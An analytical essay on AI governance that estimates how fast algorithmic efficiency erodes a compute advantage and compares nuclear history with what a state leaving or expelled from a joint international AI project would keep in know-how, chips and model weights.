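A bomb built to the plutonium design of 1945 would still explode today. An AI model from a few years ago also still works, but its training recipe is no longer competitive because algorithmic efficiency keeps improving (developers need less and less compute to reach a given level of performance).

Estimates of the rate vary widely. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed for the main stage of training had fallen about threefold a year, with a margin of error of 1.5 to 64 in the updated version that Epoch AI reports. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Another 2025 estimate, by Ho and different colleagues, was about sixfold, with a range of 2 to 50. The current estimate in Epoch AI's essay is around tenfold once all stages of training are included.

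Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, asked how fast the compute needed to match a level of performance falls once somebody has reached it. This question is narrower, but it matters more for a former partner. Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, identified the models that had reached each score on a combined index of tests with the least compute, then measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average across performance levels was nearly 60-fold.

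The yearly fall at individual levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold. One critic suspected that two inefficient models had inflated the result. Scher removed them and got 16-fold and 44-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection. Newer models may also have had more training aimed at the tests, which would make catching up look easier than it is. Scher's overall guess for the next year was 20-fold, with a range of 2 to 200.

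Followers can distil from the leader's models, copy whatever it publishes, and be confident that the goal is achievable, as French bomb designers were after Hiroshima. OpenAI kept its work on reasoning models secret for about ten months before releasing the first, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek came close to matching it within months.

These rates give a rough idea of what a shortage of compute costs. Suppose a developer has k times less compute than the first model to reach some level of performance, and the compute needed for that level falls by a factor of g each year. The developer reaches that level after t years, where

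t = log k / log g.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Delay with 10 times less compute | Delay with 100 times less compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years |

With a tenfold shortage, the delay ranges from seven months to about two years, close to the estimates for the British and Chinese bombs. The formula assumes that new methods reach the developer as quickly as they reach everyone else. The highest rates probably also depend on distillation, so a developer without access to the leading models would take longer. Meanwhile, the leaders would have advanced, since the training compute of frontier models has grown about fivefold a year.

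The ageing of know-how therefore both helps and hurts a supplier. If efficiency improves threefold a year, someone who learns nothing new after leaving will, two years later, need nine times as much compute as the leaders to get the same result. But methods published in the meantime will let them match what the supplier had when they left with less compute.

The open-weight lag, the time by which freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones, is another measure of how long an advantage lasts. Epoch AI estimates it at about four months. A stolen model would lose much of its value if anyone could download something nearly as good a few months later. But the lag could grow if closed developers prevented distillation of their models. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck says he thinks developers of open-weight models probably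 relied substantially on distillation. If so, their own methods are further behind than their models suggest.

### How much secrecy protects

Buck and Aschenbrenner disagree about how valuable the leading companies' secrets are. Aschenbrenner ranks them among America's main assets in AI. He reasons that these companies have stopped publishing their advances, so several years of threefold gains could give them an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute. He also thinks companies could protect their secrets, because perhaps a few dozen people need to know the details of any one breakthrough. He notes that some trading firms keep their methods secret even though an employee could explain them to a competitor in an hour.

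Buck estimates that joining a frontier company would tell him about as much as seeing two and a half months into the future. He thinks technical methods are the least important part of what insiders know. One such method is how to balance model size against training data, which people at OpenAI and Anthropic had worked out before Google DeepMind published the result.

Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Buck was judging what would help someone trying to make AI safe, while a competitor would care much more about methods that save compute. He also talks to company staff regularly, so he starts with more information than most outsiders. But he explicitly doubts that companies have much "secret sauce". By the formula above, even Aschenbrenner's lower figure, a tenfold advantage, would last ten months at a 16-fold rate of catch-up and two years at a threefold rate.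 That is several times longer than Buck's estimate, so some of the disagreement is real.

Aschenbrenner predicted that open models would fall well behind unless the secrets leaked, and they have not. The secrets may have leaked, rivals may have rediscovered them, or distillation may have made up for not having them. These explanations have different implications for a supplier, but all three suggest it would be hard to keep a lead by secrecy alone. Mertens and colleagues also found that developers' own techniques contributed only modestly at the frontier.

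*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and describes the role of secrecy as contested. Grace found that the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed had limited or ambiguous success at best. Toby Ord, a philosopher, concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key ideas would leak even under security as tight as Los Alamos's, leaving rivals close behind. Zaidi and Dafoe argued that secrecy can damage the trust needed for cooperation.

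Withholding a single method probably keeps a supplier ahead for months, or perhaps a year for something as important as reasoning models. The advantage from experience with large training runs should last longer, because that experience is harder to pass on in conversation. But experienced staff take it with them when they leave.

### When AI does more of the research

Some researchers worry that their skills will be worth less once AI systems do more of the work of building new models. If they are right, part of the know-how will move from people's heads into model weights, which a developer can keep on its own servers. A laboratory that relied on another country's model to design its experiments would lose much of its research capacity as soon as the supplier switched it off. Its staff would keep their judgement, but they might be out of practice at the work the model had been doing.

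Frontier AI know-how would be easier to take back than nuclear know-how only if no outsider had a copy of the weights. Aschenbrenner's greatest fear is that China will steal a model capable of doing AI research and immediately use it to build better ones, even if China had been far behind. Such a theft would supply a whole research staff at once, which no nuclear spy could have done.

The thief would still need chips to run the stolen AI researchers and test their ideas. Economic models of automated research often use a number r, defined so that each doubling of total research effort multiplies efficiency by 2 to the power r. If r is greater than 1, AI systems could keep improving themselves at an accelerating rate without more compute, but if it is less than 1, their progress would gradually slow. Existing estimates fall on both sides. Epoch AI's essay argues that compute would probably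 be a strong bottleneck, because many past gains came from using a few methods at larger scale, but it gives no firm estimate.

Automation could also make outsiders' knowledge, including what former employees remember, go out of date faster. Buck expects the leading company to release and reveal less if its own models are speeding up its research, because it would feel less pressure from competitors. Being two months behind could then matter far more than it does now. Former employees would also have fewer public models to learn from.

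### Where compute differs from fissile material

Several proposals in Hatz's review treat advanced chips as the AI counterpart of fissile material. The comparison is useful up to a point, because both are physical goods that a project cannot do without, and materials gave suppliers the most leverage in the nuclear cases.

The compute needed for a given model keeps falling, by roughly threefold a year, while physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium or enriched uranium for each bomb design. Better designs have reduced that minimum, but far more slowly. A limit on chips that blocks a certain kind of model today may not block it in three years.

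AI models are also easier to copy than bombs. Every additional bomb needs more fissile material, whereas a developer needs the training compute only once and can then copy the weights with almost no further resources. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did. Withholding chips from a former partner that already has the weights would limit how widely it could use the model, but would not take the model away.

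Chips also have many more uses than plutonium, so withholding them costs a supplier more. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that American export controls cost Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, about $8 billion in sales in one quarter, and argues that the controls may also have spurred competitors. Chip use is also harder to check, since the same data centre can train a language model or serve ordinary customers.

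The outcome of a cutoff would also depend on who owned the chips. A partner that rented compute from its supplier could lose access overnight and would have to find another seller, as Israel did when France stopped supplying uranium. A partner with its own data centre would keep the chips, as China kept its Soviet reactor. But chips fall behind newer ones within a few years, while plutonium stays usable for decades, so a supplier that refused to sell replacements would still gain some leverage over time.

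## What a departing member would carry out of a joint AI project

No group of states seems to be training frontier AI models together yet. The closest project is the European Future AI Lab, which European countries have agreed to set up with private companies to rely less on American and Chinese providers. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the lab will begin with more than €1 billion and should open in the second quarter of 2027. That is not much money for training frontier models, since Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, forecast that a computing cluster for models of the GPT-6 generation would cost $10 billion to $100 billion.

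Nobody has left a joint AI project, so a departure can be studied only through proposals for such projects. These proposals cover joining and voting at much greater length than leaving.

### How the proposals treat knowledge and exit

The most detailed plan for a joint AI project is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, calls the plan a best guess. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would found the project with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The founders would hire one or more companies to build the models and promise not to train frontier models for AI research elsewhere.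 The plan is based on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies created in 1964 to run a global satellite network.

The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, but major decisions would need two thirds. Forethought adds two physical safeguards in case Washington tries to seize the project once it has AGI. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founding member a part, so that unlocking them would require two thirds of the founders. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, with kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could use.

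Six of the nine founders would have to combine their parts of the key to unlock the weights, so a founder that left could not unlock them alone, and the other eight still could. If four founders left together, the remaining five could not unlock the weights unless the project had already issued new parts. The encryption would protect stored weights better than weights in use, because chips need the unencrypted numbers to run a model.

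The draft treaty has no clause on leaving or on expelling a member. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke (2026) quotes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a party cannot withdraw from a treaty with no withdrawal clause unless the parties meant to allow it, the nature of the treaty implies it, or all parties agree. A member that wanted to leave would therefore probably face a legal dispute first. The treaty would also be interim, and members would have to replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Negotiating the replacement would be an obvious time for a member unhappy with its share to leave.

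Belfield proposes a partnership between the American government, its allies and private companies, and expects Washington to make the final decisions. Allies would have no formal vote but could raise objections and withdraw. The computing clusters would be in the United States, protected by the American national security community. Belfield associates American worries about letting allies in with Klaus Fuchs. Members would either use the finished models over the internet or receive the weights through licensed companies and agencies at home, under monitoring to prevent copying.

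AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and five others, describes a deal called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies would keep their own data centres rather than form a joint laboratory, but the plan would pool more knowledge than either of the joint projects. Almost all research, including code and training methods, would become public at once, while the weights and much of the training data would stay inside guarded data centres. A supplement, *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, limits the data that could leave those centres to about a megabyte a second. At that rate, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take nearly 12 days, even if the thief used the whole allowance.

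In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explains that if the Plan A deal ended, each side would use kill switches to destroy the computing power the other had built since the deal began. Both would keep the published research.

Finke's paper is the only one of these works mainly about exit, but it concerns agreements to limit AI, in which members share no know-how. Finke recommends letting members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because that is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. The other members would then have time to respond if an outsider started catching up. Finke would leave the clause out if no outsider could build frontier AI, partly because states have disputed the use of such clauses before. North Korea invoked a similar clause in 2003 to leave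 the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb three years later, but many members still do not recognise its withdrawal.

### Leaving by choice and being expelled

The table shows what a member would probably keep and lose in two cases, one where it chooses to leave and one where the strongest member expels it. Where the proposals have no rule, the table gives the most natural reading of them.

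| Proposal | Member that leaves by choice | Member that the strongest partner expels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forethought's joint project | Keeps its people's knowledge, and limited access to models if it trains no frontier models. Loses its vote, the use of the weights and the right to buy frontier chips | Keeps its people's knowledge, and perhaps data centres on its soil if nobody shuts them down. May also lose all trade in AI products |
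| Belfield's allied partnership | Keeps its people's knowledge, its own chip factories and power plants, and any weights already delivered. Loses the American clusters and future models | Much the same, but with no time to prepare |
| AI Futures Project's Plan A | Keeps the published research and older chips. Loses the computing power it built after the deal | Neither power can expel the other. If one ends the deal, both lose their newer computing power |
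| Finke's limits on AI | Keeps all its own know-how, since members pooled none. Must wait four months | No provision for expulsion |

A member that leaves by choice can prepare by sending more of its researchers into the project, moving them between teams and delaying its announcement until they have learned what it needs. An expelled member has only what its people already know. The Chinese technicians at Lanzhou had less than two weeks to study the Soviet drawings of their cyclotron before the engineers took the drawings away.

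A notice period would therefore work differently in a joint project than in Finke's agreement. A member that announced its departure and stayed for four months could spend that time learning. The project could cut off that member's access on the day of the announcement, but members would then have good reason to announce as late as possible.

Forethought's draft for the project counts refusing a state that wants to join and enforcing the members' agreements among the major decisions, but does not mention expelling an existing member. The United States could expel a member alone with its 52 percent if expulsion counted as an ordinary decision, but would need other countries' votes to reach two thirds if it counted as enforcement. Either way, the project would have to cancel the member's access to the kill switches before telling it, or the member could shut down everyone's data centres before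 leaving.

The table also oversimplifies "its people's knowledge." Forethought expects the project to hire companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so most of the people who knew how to train the models would work for an American firm. A departing government could ask its citizens at these companies to come home, but it could not order them to, and many might stay. Security rules could leave the allies Belfield describes with even less knowledge. He notes that many American government sites employ only US citizens. If the clusters did the same, an ally could pay for the project for years and have hardly anyone who had worked on a model.

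Weights that Belfield's project had already delivered would be the hardest thing to recover. He compares them to low-enriched uranium that a central plant ships to power stations under inspection. A supplier can eventually shut down a reactor by stopping deliveries, because the reactor uses up its fuel, but a model runs for as long as its owner has chips and electricity. The monitors meant to prevent copying would probably have to leave when the member did.

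### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose the project's methods improve threefold a year, so that each year it needs a third as much compute to get the same result. Suppose also that public methods trail the project's by four months, about as long as open-weight models trail closed ones. On the day it left, a departing member would know methods four months ahead of the public's, and an outsider would need about 1.4 times as much compute to match its results, since 3 to the power of 4/12 is 1.44. If methods improved sixfold a year, the outsider would need about 1.8 times as much.

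This is a small lead for a state that may have spent billions on the project, and it lasts only until public methods catch up four months later. If the departing member learns nothing new, after a year its methods are a third as efficient as the project's. If it also has only a tenth of the project's compute, its effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods) is a thirtieth of the project's.

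More generally, let g be the project's yearly gain in efficiency, h the leaver's, t the years since it left, and s its compute as a fraction of the project's. Then

gap = (g / h)^t / s.

A departing member that learns nothing has h = 1, so the project is 3 / 0.1 = 30 times ahead after a year. If the departing member's methods then start improving threefold a year again, it will take about three years to reach the level the project had at that point, and the project will have advanced further by then.

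| What the leaver does in its first year, with a tenth of the project's compute | Gap if methods improve 3-fold a year | Gap if they improve 6-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learns nothing new | 30 times | 60 times |
| Doubles its efficiency through its own research | 15 times | 30 times |
| Adopts public methods as they appear, four months late | 14 times | 18 times |

Doubling efficiency in a year is hard for a small program, yet at threefold progress it does no better than reading what others publish. Most of the remaining gap comes from the shortage of chips. The table also assumes that the project's compute stays ten times larger than the leaver's. If the project's compute grew fivefold over the year while the leaver's stayed the same, the gap of 30 would become 150.

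If the leaver kept a copy of the weights, it could run the project's best model from the first day, though with a tenth of the chips it could run only about a tenth as many copies. The weights would narrow its gap in training the next model only if they helped with research. If the model did enough of that research to double the leaver's efficiency in a year, the gap would fall from 30 to 15, the same as in the second row. After four months the leaver could download a model about as good, so the weights would also be worth only about four months.

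That result depends heavily on how far the public trails the project, which the project's own rules could change. Forethought wants the members to have at least a short monopoly on AGI. If that left the public two years behind the project instead of four months, a departing member's knowledge would be equivalent to having 3 × 3 = 9 times as much compute, and a copy of the weights would stay valuable for two years. The better a project kept its secrets, the more a member could gain by leaving with them. Under Plan A, a departing member would have almost no lead over the public, because everyone would already have the methods.

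The example leaves out tacit knowledge. A team that had taken part in the project's largest training runs would waste less compute on failed runs of its own, but no formula captures that saving well. This omission is the strongest reason to think 1.4 is too low.

### What the nuclear cases suggest about the design

Exit terms matter most before members share anything, because each can still refuse to share. The nuclear cases support this. Britain's scientists left their records at Los Alamos, as they had agreed, and had to repeat the experiments. General Groves tried to restrain the French scientists in Canada only after they had learned what mattered and told de Gaulle. But promises alone did not last. Guéron had sworn secrecy, and the Hyde Park understanding did not stop Congress from passing the McMahon Act. A joint AI project would need to back its exit terms with legislation or physical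 controls, such as Forethought's divided weights.

Belfield suggests starting with a pilot project, then having members decide every year or two whether to pay for the next stage. He wants this mainly so that governments can invest gradually and build trust, but it would also let members see how their partners behave before sharing more. The order of sharing matters too. Moscow could withhold the model bomb, which it had not yet delivered, but not the training it had already given thousands of Chinese engineers. A cautious AI project would let members use its models first and give them the weights last, and would decide early how many of their researchers could work on training.

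Expulsion can also create a rival. Pakistan is a better example of this than Britain or China, which both wanted a bomb before they lost their partners. After France withdrew from Pakistan's reprocessing plant, Pakistan got uranium and a weapon design from China. An expelled member of an AI project could likewise take its people and factories to the project's main competitor. Forethought thinks allies could threaten to supply China with chips or chipmaking machines if the United States tried to build AGI alone. A state that Washington had expelled would have more reason to do so.

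One expelled member would probably be a weak rival. In the example it was 14 to 30 times behind after a year, and according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, though several together could keep some technological independence. Belfield writes that such a group might have Dutch and East Asian chip production, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap power from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He considers a project without the United States a second-best choice, partly because Japan and South Korea rely on Washington for their defence. South Korea gave up its nuclear program in the 1970s when Washington threatened to withdraw that protection. Expulsion is therefore most dangerous to the strongest member if it alarms several others into leaving too.

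What a departing member must rebuild depends on where its people worked. British scientists had never entered Hanford, so Britain had to work out plutonium production for itself. In a US-led AI project, Britain might contribute researchers while the clusters stood in America. If it left, it would be much as it was in 1946, with people who understood the work but no facilities to do it in. A country that hosted one of Forethought's data centres would know how to run a cluster and might even keep the chips, but American companies would know how to train the models.

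The designer of a joint AI project could make departures harder by giving every member a role that was useless on its own. The members would notice, as Clement Attlee did in 1946 when he reminded Truman that Britain had accepted the wartime division of work expecting to share the results. A government that remembered this would ask for a role in training the models, or for copies of the results as the work progressed.

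### Whether members should want the knowledge to spread

All this assumes that the project loses something when a member leaves with its know-how, but Plan A treats wide access as good in itself. If several countries could build equally good models, no company or government could dominate the rest. Companies would also have less reason to race for secret methods they could not keep, and outside experts could check whether a model was safe or had hidden loyalties to its maker. The supplement's "very rough" guess is that 67 percent of progress in algorithms would leak to outsiders under this plan. If researchers worked inside a security boundary but could go home, the guess is 47 percent, and the supplement expects most of those leaks to come from people leaving. If researchers lived on site and could not leave, the guess is 14 percent. The writers admit that they are not security experts.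 But people cross the security boundary when a member departs, so a project that wanted to keep its methods from a former member would need something close to the strictest version.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a partnership that shared knowledge without a rupture. Members had free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. In the 1960s, European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. The agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share of the votes at 40 percent, down from an initial 60.1 percent, and set up a procedure for launching separate systems. By the 1980s, regional networks such as Eutelsat were competing with Intelsat, though Forethought does not claim that the shared data made those networks possible. Competition from regional networks, domestic systems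 and fibre-optic cables forced Intelsat to lower its prices. It became a private company in 2001, largely because developed countries no longer supported it. However, satellites were much less dangerous than AGI would be, and the armed forces had separate systems.

In *Total research transparency would be nice*, an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, likes the idea of publishing all research but doubts it will happen, because companies would have to give up enormously valuable intellectual property and the United States much of its lead over China. The deal could also collapse. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* notes that the plan would pause software progress around 2030 while computing power grew about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then failed, with the methods public and the chips built, AI could improve far faster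 than if nobody had paused. The kill switches are meant to prevent this, so the case for publishing everything depends on their working. Even *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, which favours the approach, rates a breakdown as a bigger and more underrated risk than secret projects.

In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter wanted advanced AI research kept secret and limited to researchers with security clearance, with Chinese officials and scientists constantly present in American laboratories and vice versa. Another participant objected that if the researchers found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know it, and either could secretly use it. The objection applies to any joint project that keeps its methods from the public but shares them among its members. Efficient enough methods would make chips matter less, and a government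 could then break the agreement without formally leaving.
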